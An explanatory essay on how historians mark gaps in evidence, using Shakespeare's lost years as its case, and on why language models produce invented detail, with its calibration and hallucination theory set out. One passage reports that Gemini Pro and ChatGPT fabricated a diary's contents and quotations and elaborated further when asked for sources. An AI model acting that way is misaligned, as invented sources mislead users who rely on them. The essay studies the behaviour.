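# Whether generative models can represent historical uncertainty and acknowledge gaps in evidence

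## Gaps in the historical record and how language models produce text

Generative models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of examples to produce text, images or sound. The most familiar are language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and which people often use to look up history. Many historical questions have documented answers. For others, the evidence has been lost, never existed, or supports several answers, so a good response has to describe the state of the evidence, either alongside a fact or instead of one. Historians have established ways of doing this. It is harder to say whether generative models can do it too. A well-known gap in English literary biography shows what the task involves.

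### Shakespeare between 1585 and 1592

William Shakespeare's twins, Hamnet and Judith, were christened at Stratford-upon-Avon on 2 February 1585, when he was twenty, according to the Shakespeare Navigators' *Timeline of Shakespeare Life to 1592*. Lambert (1904), in *Cartae Shakespeareanae*, a catalogue of the surviving documents, lists the entry under February 1584 because the English year then began on 25 March. The next firm record of him comes from London, in a pamphlet called *Greene's Groatsworth of Wit*. History Today's *Shakespeare's Lost Years* dates its entry in the Stationers' Register, the book trade's list of new titles, to 20 September 1592. The pamphlet attacks an "upstart Crow" who believes himself "the onely Shake-scene in a countrey". The insult puns on Shakespeare's name and twists a line from *Henry VI, Part 3*, and Wolfe, in *Greenes, groats-worth of witte*, calls it the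 earliest known allusion to him as a playwright.

There is one document for the remaining seven and a half years. Shakespeare's father John had mortgaged land at Wilmcote for £40. He later complained to the Court of Queen's Bench that the lender's heir had promised another £20 if John, his wife Mary and "their son William" confirmed the heir's title, but never paid. Lambert prints an abstract of the complaint, which names William as a party to a family property deal but does not show where he was living or how he earned money. Shakespeare Documented's *KB 27/1311/1, rotulus 516* dates the court roll to 9 October 1589. The complaint refers back to "Michaelmas term last", which is probably why some historians date the action to 1588.

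Later generations filled the gaps in Shakespeare's biography. In 1681 the antiquary John Aubrey wrote that Shakespeare had been a country schoolmaster in his youth. Nicholas Rowe, in the biography that opens his 1709 edition of the plays, wrote that the young Shakespeare stole deer from Sir Thomas Lucy's park, was prosecuted by Lucy, and responded with a rude ballad before fleeing to London. Brian Cummings, a professor of English interviewed by the Folger Shakespeare Library (2022), points out that this story was useful to Rowe because nothing else connected Shakespeare's life in Stratford to his career in the London theatre, and trouble with the law gave him a reason to leave in a hurry. According to the Shakespeare Birthplace Trust, no record from the time mentions the poaching. But a clergyman named Richard Davies, who died in 1708, wrote down a similar story, so both versions may come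 from local gossip.

Modern biographers have suggested that Shakespeare may have joined the Queen's Men, the leading company of the day, to replace a dead actor. The company was one of five travelling troupes that performed at Stratford in 1587, and on 13 June that year one of its members killed another, William Knell, in a fight at Thame. Lyons (2012), in *Shakespeare*, finds the idea attractive but says there is no evidence for it. The Stratford visit may have come before Knell's death, and Lyons doubts that the best troupe in the country would have replaced a leading man with a beginner who knew none of its plays.

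The older anecdotes also fit one another suspiciously well. De Grazia, in *Shakespeare's Anecdotal Character*, observes that Shakespeare keeps overstepping in these stories. He poaches, libels Lucy, and years later writes an epitaph consigning a neighbour to the devil. The surviving documents instead show him buying property and acquiring a coat of arms. Stories can share a tone and match what readers expect of a genius even if none of the events happened.

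Bearman (2015), in *William Shakespeare*, decides what a biographer may claim by weighing probabilities. A parish register, recopied in the late 1590s, records the baptism of a William Shakespeare on 26 April 1564, and Bearman puts the accuracy of that entry at 99 per cent. He puts the probability that Shakespeare was the son of the John and Mary in the Wilmcote lawsuit "well into the 90% category". Where circumstantial evidence makes a claim more likely than not, the biographer may make it with a "probably" attached. The biographer may still mention a less likely claim as a possibility, but Bearman objects to building a wider case on it. The lack of evidence that Shakespeare was a recusant (a Catholic who refused to attend the established church) also does not establish that he wasn't one. For the years in question, the biographer can say that Shakespeare was known as a playwright in London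 by September 1592, and that nobody knows when or why he left Stratford.

### Four ways of not knowing

A historical question can have problems other than an unknown answer. Four situations need separate names because the right answer differs in each.

A fact may be documented somewhere and still be *unknown to the model* because the model did not learn it. The Press and Journal reported the discovery in the National Archives of twenty-one documents about John Shakespeare's legal troubles, including a writ for a debt of £132 to the Crown. A language model trained only on text written before the discovery could not have learned this figure, and neither could a historian who had not seen the writ. This kind of ignorance can be remedied by consulting the documents.

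A matter is *unrecorded* when no evidence on it is known to survive, so looking for an answer does not help. Shakespeare's reason for leaving Stratford and the end of his schooling are both unrecorded. Bearman notes that the school's records are lost, yet Rowe stated that John Shakespeare's money troubles forced him to withdraw his son, and two centuries later Lambert saw "little doubt" about it and put the boy's age at about eleven. The money troubles are documented, but the withdrawal from school is not.

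Other claims are *inferred* from indirect evidence, with no source that states them. Shakespeare's birthday is the standard example. The register records his baptism on 26 April, and biographers infer from this that he was born on 23 April. Repetition can also make an inference seem more certain than it is. In *Johannes Fac Totum*, van Es examines the belief that Shakespeare was an actor before he was a playwright, which the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* calls "clear". Van Es traces it to the "upstart Crow" sentence, which mentions a "Players hyde" and calls its target a *Johannes fac totum*. An earlier scholar took that phrase to mean a universal genius, and so took the target to be a presumptuous actor. But van Es checked seventy-one recorded uses of *fac totum* in English books before 1700 and never found that sense. In the sixteenth century the phrase, used alone, meant a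 servant who did various menial jobs. Van Es thinks Shakespeare more likely came to the theatre as a writer, did odd jobs there and acted later, as the playwright Thomas Heywood seems to have done. This is also an inference, and van Es admits that certainty is impossible.

A matter is *disputed* when the sources conflict or the scholars who read them disagree. The authorship of that same sentence is disputed. The title page names Robert Greene, who had just died, but Wolfe reports that scholars now favour Henry Chettle, who prepared the pamphlet for the press, or the writer Thomas Nashe, or both. Chettle and Nashe each denied authorship in print. In June 2025 the University of Leeds announced a study that compared the pamphlet's vocabulary, including small words such as "a" and "the", with texts that each candidate certainly wrote. The result points to Nashe for the "upstart Crow" lines.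 A good answer would say that the study strengthens the case for Nashe, but would still mention Chettle and the two denials.

The categories overlap slightly. Van Es, for example, has turned an inference into a dispute. A question can also move from one category to another when someone finds new evidence in an archive. Bearman considers a major find about Shakespeare himself unlikely, since scholars have searched the surviving archives for his name more thoroughly than for anyone else's.

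### How historians mark uncertainty

Historians express much of their uncertainty through small devices in ordinary prose. A range such as "between 1585 and 1592" gives the limits that the evidence sets. Sometimes the evidence sets only one limit. A pamphlet of 1592 parodies *Henry VI, Part 3*, so Shakespeare had written the play by then, but the parody gives no earliest date. Words such as "perhaps" and "probably" show how confident the writer is in a claim, and a footnote lets the reader check that confidence against the source. Writers can misjudge how confident to be. Rowe thought it "probable" that Shakespeare learned his Latin at a free school, which most biographers still accept. But he also wrote that Queen Elizabeth "without doubt" showed Shakespeare marks of favour, and de Grazia shows that his evidence for this was largely the plays themselves.

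Editors can also print a document's conflicting readings together. John Shakespeare's application for a coat of arms survives in two drafts from 1596. Lambert prints one and gives the main variants of the other in brackets and notes, so readers can see that William Shakespeare's maternal grandfather is "Esquire" in one draft and has the lower rank of "Gent." in the other.

Editors of inscriptions and papyri, who constantly work with incomplete texts, have the most exact system for marking gaps. Since the 1930s, most have used the Leiden conventions, a shared set of signs for the condition of a damaged text. Saxa Loquuntur's *Sigla, Numerals & Abbreviations* lists the basic signs, and the Inscriptions of Aphrodisias, an edition of texts from an ancient city in modern Turkey, adds a question mark for doubtful restorations.

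| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `[abc]` | Letters lost from the original, which the editor has restored |
| `[abc?]` | The same, but the restoration is tentative |
| `[...]` | Three letters lost, one dot for each, with no restoration |
| `[— — —]` | A gap of unknown length, with no restoration |
| `a(bc)` | An abbreviation that the editor has written out in full |

In an invented example, an editor transcribes a damaged English gravestone as "Here l[ies] John [.....], baker". The editor vouches for the letters outside the brackets. The letters in the first pair of brackets are a conjecture that hardly anyone would contest. The dots in the second pair mark a gap with room for five letters, which the editor declines to guess. A reader who wants to propose "Smith" knows that it fits, but that nothing else on the stone supports it.

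Editors also mark uncertainty in the measurement itself. *Epigraphic Conventions*, from the IRT2009 edition of inscriptions from Roman Libya, has one notation for a gap of about four letters and another for a gap of unknown size. A large papyrus database treats any count above eight illegible letters as approximate, according to EpiDoc, a standard for encoding such texts on computers.

Narrative history does not mark gaps with brackets, and historians do fill them. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood defended the practice in *The Idea of History* (1946). Suppose the sources put Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later one, with nothing about the journey. The historian may write that Caesar travelled from Rome to Gaul, because those two fixed points require it. Collingwood compared this with looking away from a ship at sea, finding it somewhere else a few minutes later, and having to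 imagine it passing through the places between. But if the historian adds the names of people Caesar met on the road and what he told them, the evidence does not require those details, and the result belongs in a novel. On this account a biographer may write that Shakespeare went from Stratford to London, but not that Lucy's men pursued him. Collingwood also held that historians have to establish the fixed points by criticising their sources, rather than take them as given.

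Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, was more concerned with how the gaps arise. *Silencing the Past* (1995) identifies four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build narratives, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant. Shakespeare's case has examples of each. As far as anyone knows, nobody wrote down why he left home. The business papers of his acting company are lost. Biographers retrieve a writ of 1596 because it names him, though it also names two women, Dorothy Soer and Anne Lee. Scholars searched the archives because he had become the national poet, and nobody made a comparable search for Soer and Lee. Some writers have responded to such silences with open speculation, as in Saidiya Hartman's "critical fabulation", which imagines lives that the archive of slavery left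 out.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. These pieces, called *tokens*, are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands.

When a user types a *prompt* (a question or an instruction), the software cuts it into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. A neural network then combines these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the billions of adjustable numbers that training has set. Out of the last layer comes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Write $z_i$ for the score of token $i$. The software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

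$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the prompt is "In 1587 Shakespeare was living in" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with made-up scores of 2 for "Stratford", 1.5 for "London" and 0 for "Lancashire". Their probabilities are about 57, 35 and 8 per cent at a temperature of 1, and about 72, 27 and 1 per cent at 0.5.

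Next the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, attaches it to the end of the text, and repeats the whole computation on the longer text. It goes on until it draws a special token that marks the end. If the first draw is "London", every later step starts from a text in which Shakespeare was living in London. This is also why the same question can get different answers on different occasions. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it:

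$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

Many recent models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. They produce the reasoning in the same way, token by token.

The parameters get their values in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous collection of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training software compares these with the actual next token and computes a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50 per cent and 4.6 for one given 1 per cent. After each batch of text, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

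After pretraining, a language model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it further on sample conversations, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for results that a program can check. The model still generates text one token at a time, but the probabilities change so that a helpful-sounding answer is now likely to follow a question.

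Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a *hallucination*. The term fits badly where the historical record is empty. If a model generates the claim that Shakespeare joined the Queen's Men in June 1587, nobody can show that the claim is false, only that no source supports it. *Invented detail* is a better name for a specific, unsupported claim like this, whether or not it happens to be true.

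*Calibration* is the match between the confidence attached to claims and how often those claims turn out to be right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 70 per cent confidence and about seventy are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The confidence can be a figure that the model writes in its answer or one that researchers calculate from its internal probabilities, and the two may differ. With either figure, researchers can measure calibration only on answers they can check, so they cannot test it on claims about where Shakespeare was in 1587.

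*Abstention* means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". A language model can produce these words, because they are made of tokens like any others. Taken literally, the historian Heppler (2025) was therefore wrong to write in *Generative AI and the Work of History* that generative AI cannot say "I don't know" or that the evidence supports no strong conclusion. It is harder for a model to choose the right words and produce them at the right moment. "I don't know" describes the speaker, while "No record survives" is a claim about the archives and can be mistaken even when the speaker is careful. For example, the Shakespeare Birthplace Trust's *Shakespeare's 'Lost Years'* states that there is no documentary evidence of his life between 1585 and 1592, which overlooks the lawsuit over Wilmcote.

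## Why predicting text leads to invented detail

Language models copy some of their false statements from pretraining text, which contains legends and mistakes. A model that has processed hundreds of retellings of Shakespeare's deer-poaching can easily produce another. But copying doesn't explain a date that appears in no source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season. The paper proves that pretraining would lead to errors like these even if every sentence in the training text were true.

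### Predicting lunches

The argument goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which imagines a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. When a phone keyboard suggests the next word after "tuna", "sandwich" and "salad" are both good suggestions. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will produce fluent reports of lunches that nobody ate, because the lunches Alexa Wilkins might have had that day vastly outnumber those she had.

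Kalai and Vempala call such facts *arbitrary*, meaning that a model cannot work out the missing ones from the facts in its training text. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new sums. The two researchers found no statistical reason for a model to invent answers where a rule exists.

They also argue that a program that composed whole documents at once would produce the same falsehoods as one writing token by token from the same probabilities, since any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for successive tokens. They therefore reject the popular explanation that models invent things because their earlier tokens leave no accurate way to continue. Writing token by token may still add errors, since a real model has limited computation for each step.

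### The validity reduction

The 2025 paper compares generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that does badly at judging must also do badly at generating. Their proof is a *reduction*, which turns a question about generated text into one about classification, where researchers have studied the causes of error for decades.

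A finite set of plausible statements is divided into valid statements, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the sizes of these sets. The training text contains only valid statements and comes from a distribution in which statement $x$ has probability $p(x)$. The trained model generates $x$ with probability $\hat{p}(x)$. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to the statements in $\mathcal{E}$.

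For the judging task, toss a coin. On heads, draw a statement from $p$. On tails, pick one of the errors, each with the same chance. A classifier sees the statement and has to label it valid or invalid. A language model can do this without any further training, if one applies a simple rule to its probabilities: label $x$ valid when $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") be the share of labels that are wrong. Then

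$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of statements that the rule labels valid. Then $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to those statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

To follow the proof with numbers, suppose the rule wrongly accepts 10 per cent of all errors. Each has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up more than 10 per cent of the model's output. Suppose the rule also rejects valid statements that account for 30 per cent of the training distribution. The accepted statements then account for the other 70 per cent, and if $\delta$ is zero, they also make up 70 per cent of the model's output. The other 30 per cent must be rejected statements. Very little of it can be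 valid, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Nearly all of it is therefore errors, which, added to the accepted errors, bring the model's error rate to at least about 40 per cent. Because of the coin toss, the classifier's error rate is half of 10 plus half of 30, or 20 per cent, which explains the factor of two.

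In an extreme case, the bound can nearly equal the true error rate. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 1,000 people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible statements, ignoring leap years, of which only 1,000 are valid. Each statement's probability is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule rejects everything and is wrong half the time. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

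The result depends heavily on $\delta$. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites sentences from an error-free training text. Neither is a good model of the language it trained on, and pretraining rewards good models. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the training penalty when one scales all the probabilities in $\mathcal{A}$ up or down together. If the slope is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the penalty, so a well-trained base model (one that has only been pretrained) should have a small $\delta$. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. Those measurements concern a choice among four letters, so they support the assumption that $\delta$ is small but don't test it on free text.

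The general theorem adds prompts. Each prompt $c$ has its own set of valid responses $\mathcal{V}_c$ and set of errors $\mathcal{E}_c$. The middle term becomes the largest $|\mathcal{V}_c|$ divided by the smallest $|\mathcal{E}_c|$. The valid responses can now include "I don't know".

### Facts that appear once

Judging validity is hardest for arbitrary facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, illustrates this with photographs of pets. A program given enough examples can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but it could not learn to label a new photograph with the pet's birthday, however many examples it had.

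A model's errors on such facts depend on how many of them the training text lacks. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the text itself, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one statement from the text at random, its fact will be missing from the rest exactly when it occurred once. So the share of statements whose fact occurs once is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source would contain a fact not yet in the text.

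A calibrated model reserves about that much probability for facts it has not seen. But it can't tell which of the unseen possibilities are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

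Here $N$ is the number of question-and-answer pairs in the training text, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of questions that the text answers exactly once. The second term depends on the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample and shrinks as the text grows. As before, $\delta$ is the calibration gap.

Imagine a register of 1,000 people with arbitrary birth dates. The training text gives the dates of 200 people once each and of another 100 people eight times each, for a total of 1,000 statements, and it never mentions the other 700 people. The first term is 200/1,000, so a calibrated base model that always answers should be wrong at least about 20 per cent of the time.

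That figure is only the leading term. With 1,000 statements the allowance for sampling is larger than 100 per cent, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee gets close to 20 per cent only if the whole example grows in proportion (all figures are percentage points, with $\delta$ at zero):

| Statements in the text | Once-seen share | Wrong-answer term | Sampling term | Guaranteed error rate |
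|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 20 | 0.5 | 241.7 | none |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some efficient training method would produce a calibrated model with an error rate of no more than 20 per cent in the last row. The once-seen share is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

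The share in this example counts statements, not people. If the text gave the other 800 people's dates ten times each, it would contain 8,200 statements and the leading term would fall to 2.4 per cent. The error rate also weights people by how often the text mentions them. Someone who asked about each person in the register once would get wrong dates for about 700 of the 1,000, even from a model that had memorised every date in the text. Genealogists and local historians routinely ask questions of this kind.

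The earlier theorem has the same leading term but would not have been useful for birthdays, because its second term, 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, would be 300/364, or 82 percentage points. It works for statements with an enormous number of false variants, such as what someone ate for lunch. It also did not account for prompts or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates the theorem in terms of the unseen share. Under the theorem's assumptions, a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate at which new facts would turn up.

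### What the theorem assumes

The bound is cautious partly because it assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either assumption fails.

The theorem also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the rest, whereas historical facts often constrain one another. A model that has learned how soon Elizabethan parents baptised their children can narrow Shakespeare's birth to a few days, so the theorem only partly applies to claims that historians infer from such patterns. The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, where there is only one wrong answer and the second term equals 200 per cent. It does apply to dates, names, places and sums of money, the details that make a historical account look well researched. Kalai and Vempala point out that most titles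 of books and articles appear many times in a large corpus, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

The 2023 paper defines a fact as any arbitrary statement that has some chance of appearing in the documents the training text comes from, and counts all other arbitrary statements as hallucinations. A correct guess about where Shakespeare lived in 1587 would count as a hallucination if no document could confirm it. Hallucination in this sense is close to invented detail.

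Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the theorem. They trained bigram models, which choose each token based only on the one before it, on 10,000 lines of film data, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They raised the once-seen share from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often each line was repeated, and the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The models also became less calibrated as the share rose. This is consistent with the hallucination rate being lower than the once-seen share, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that share.

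Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent, because it shifted probability towards facts that the models had already learned well. They got similar results when they trained language models further on biographies. Across their tests, the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. These settings are small and artificial, but the results show the trade-off between hallucination and calibration that the theorem predicts. The drawback for historians is that the model generates more of what appeared repeatedly in its training data.

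### Why historical facts are rare in training text

Most people in the past left a few lines in a register, a tax roll or a court record, and often no later author has repeated those lines. For someone like Dorothy Soer, named with Shakespeare in the writ of 1596, nearly every surviving fact is arbitrary and appears in very few places.

Many such facts never get into a training text. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) reports that much was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed. Training text therefore strongly favours whatever people have printed and reprinted. Facts in untranscribed registers are documented but absent from the training text. The once-seen share may understate how many such facts there are, because it estimates only what is missing from the kind of text the model trained on.

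For unrecorded matters, the theorem implies that statements of ignorance appear in a calibrated model's output about as often as in its training text. No evidence shows why Shakespeare left Stratford, so the only valid response is some form of "nobody knows". If the training text contained the question and always gave that response, a calibrated model would learn to give it too. Adding entries that read "birth date unknown" to the register would increase $N$ without adding to $\mathcal{S}$, which would lower the bound.

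Real text rarely says that a fact is unknown, because authors mostly write about what they know. A biographer who can't find a birth date usually leaves the sentence out, which gives the model no example to learn from. In a made-up example, a thousand passages contain the words "She was born on", and 990 go on to give a date while ten say the date is unknown. Without other clues, a calibrated model will continue with a date 99 per cent of the time, whoever "she" is. Kalai and Vempala likewise say in a footnote that a model is unlikely to break off and admit that it has no idea, because its training data does not contain such retractions.

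The model does learn the tone of these passages. Obituaries and biographical dictionaries present dates in a regular way, repeated millions of times, and models reproduce it almost perfectly. The date itself is arbitrary and can't be worked out from that pattern. An author who writes "on 14 March 1571" has normally looked the date up, and readers take the precision as a sign of that. A model can produce the same phrase without having seen any record of the event.

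Famous gaps are an exception, because a model can learn them like any other often-repeated fact. Many writers have said, for example, that nobody knows where Shakespeare was during his lost years. But hardly anyone has had a reason to write about the gaps in Dorothy Soer's life. Models should therefore be better at acknowledging gaps that scholars have discussed at length than the far more numerous ones that nobody has described.

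### A diary that is not online

In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking chatbots about a source of this kind. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches with a paragraph from the wartime diary of a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019. Sand translated the paragraph himself, and it is not online. At the end of the spring 2026 semester, a strange misquotation in a student's paper made him wonder whether a language model had acquired his translation. He asked three chatbots what Setsuko had said in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that US forces captured in 1944.

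Google's Gemini Pro replied that Setsuko was a typist for a company on Saipan and summarised a diary of the battle. It claimed that the diary opened with "Now begins our cave life", a line Sand traced to an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary that is widely quoted online. It also described the diary's change from pride and duty to disillusionment. ChatGPT supplied several lines of invented quotation and called the diary "one of the most frequently cited". Both added to the story when Sand asked for their sources. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no widely known public records or verifiable historical sources on the diary.

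The real Setsuko never went to Saipan. The Japanese authorities had evacuated students to the countryside, and she was in Shizuoka, working in an aircraft factory while continuing school. In her entry, written more than a month after the battle, she was responding to a Japanese newspaper's version of American reports that civilians on the island had killed themselves. She expressed no disillusionment and hoped to be "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice".

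Sand notes that most English-language text connecting Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so a Japanese name, a diary and Saipan together made a battle diary the likely continuation. Gemini Pro's version resembles the average of many such diaries. Filling a gap with the most typical account leaves out what the source would have added. Sand values Setsuko's diary because it differs from the typical ones, showing a teenager far from the fighting who takes her view of it from propaganda.

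Sand now suspects that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI. He acknowledges that his test put only one question to three systems, so it can't show how often any of them invents sources. DeepSeek's reply also counts against his suspicion, since its chatbot is a generative model too. All three systems had been through post-training, so the theorem about base models can't fully explain the difference between them. Scoring that rewards guessing may be part of the explanation.

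### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable. The best known is *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). They assume that every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function $f$, and that a model hallucinates if its output differs from $f$ on even one input. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define $f$ so that the correct output for the first input differs from the first model's output, the correct output for the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. A variation of the proof makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

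This proof still applies if a model answers "I don't know", because the construction picks some other output as correct and the abstention counts as an error. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating, and treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also uses diagonalisation, and concludes that hallucination is pervasive in any system that handles open-ended questions.

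Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it draws its answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" when neither has the answer. The program isn't calibrated to ordinary text, so it doesn't contradict their theorem, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

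Each side is right under its own definition of hallucination. The impossibility proofs show that no program can answer every question correctly. This result is important, but calling every such failure a hallucination is odd, because a historian who says "I don't know" has not hallucinated. The proofs also don't estimate how often errors occur. A model could fail on infinitely many possible inputs and still rarely fail on the ones people actually type. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility results but argues that the probability of hallucination can be made very small.

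A program can avoid all errors by always abstaining, but then it is useless. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks how many yes-or-no questions in mathematics a program can answer without ever being wrong. In any consistent formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, some statements are provable and others are refutable, but no program can answer "yes" to all the provable ones and "no" to all the refutable ones. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory does settle.

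Questions about documents rarely run into this obstacle. A table can hold every entry in a parish register, and looking up a birth date involves nothing undecidable. To avoid inventing answers, though, a model has to abstain on everything it cannot reliably tell apart from a guess, including some facts it saw in training. How many of those facts it withholds depends on how well it can separate what it has learned from what merely sounds right, which neither the theorem nor the impossibility proofs measure.

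The counterexample also doesn't distinguish between kinds of ignorance. In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, "I don't know" is the only abstention, and it is valid for every question. It would have been an honest answer about Setsuko's diary, whereas "No such diary survives" would have been false, because the diary exists in print.

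## The difference between a plausible account and a representation of uncertainty

A language model's next-token probabilities can contain a good deal of information about uncertainty, but most of it is lost once the software picks a token.

### A mason's birth year

Imagine a master mason called Hugh of Thaxted, who appears once in a model's training text, in a building account of 1372. The prompt is "Hugh of Thaxted was born in". From other text the model has learned roughly how old master masons were and that writers favour round numbers, so it might spread its probability over 36 years:

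| Birth year | Probability (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1330 | 12 |
| 1340 | 10 |
| 1335 | 7 |
| 1332 | 5 |
| 1338 | 4 |
| Each of the other 31 years from 1315 to 1350 | 2 |

(Each figure is for the whole year, which most models write as several tokens.)

If the software draws 1338, it outputs "Hugh of Thaxted was born in 1338". This has the same form as a sentence about someone with a well-documented birth, and it leaves out the other 35 possible years. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a year drawn in this way is right about 5 per cent of the time. With the temperature close to zero, the software picks 1330 every time, which makes the answer look steadier, but it is still wrong 88 per cent of the time.

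The distribution could have supported a better sentence. The years from 1325 to 1345 hold 70 per cent of the probability, so "probably born between 1325 and 1345" would have been a fair summary. The usual measure of how widely a distribution is spread is its *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. For Hugh it is 3.37, the same as for 29 equally likely years.

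The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* gives next-word probabilities from a small open model made by Google. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most likely next word was "basketball", at 72.8 per cent. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", a name the model had no information about, it was "golf", at 12.1 per cent. Software that always picks the most likely word prints a complete and equally confident sentence in both cases.

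A single string of text can describe a distribution by listing several possible answers and identifying the most likely, as Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*. They tested whether models can do this for their own answers. To score a summary, they gave a second model either the summary or fifty sampled answers, and checked whether it filled in the missing words of a new answer the same way in both cases. Even advanced reasoning models did badly when asked to describe their uncertainty directly, but sampling many answers first and then having the model summarise them worked. For Hugh, the software would have to draw perhaps fifty birth years and show them to the model before the model could report the range accurately. Some systems for restoring damaged inscriptions avoid the problem by printing the ranked alternatives directly.

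### Two archives

Suppose that a charter in a county record office gives Hugh's birth year as 1343, but nobody has ever transcribed it. The year is documented but missing from the model's training text. In a second version of the story, the charter burned centuries ago and no other evidence survives, so the year is unrecorded. The training text is the same in both versions, so identical training produces the same parameters. Given the same prompt, the model spreads its probability over the 36 years in the same way, and no analysis of its internal activity could show whether the charter still exists.

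A model can still learn something useful about archives in general. English parishes began keeping baptism registers only in 1538, and a model that has learned this could reply that evidence for the birth of a fourteenth-century mason rarely survives. That reply would be true in both versions, but it would depend on what the model has learned about medieval records, not on the spread over birth years.

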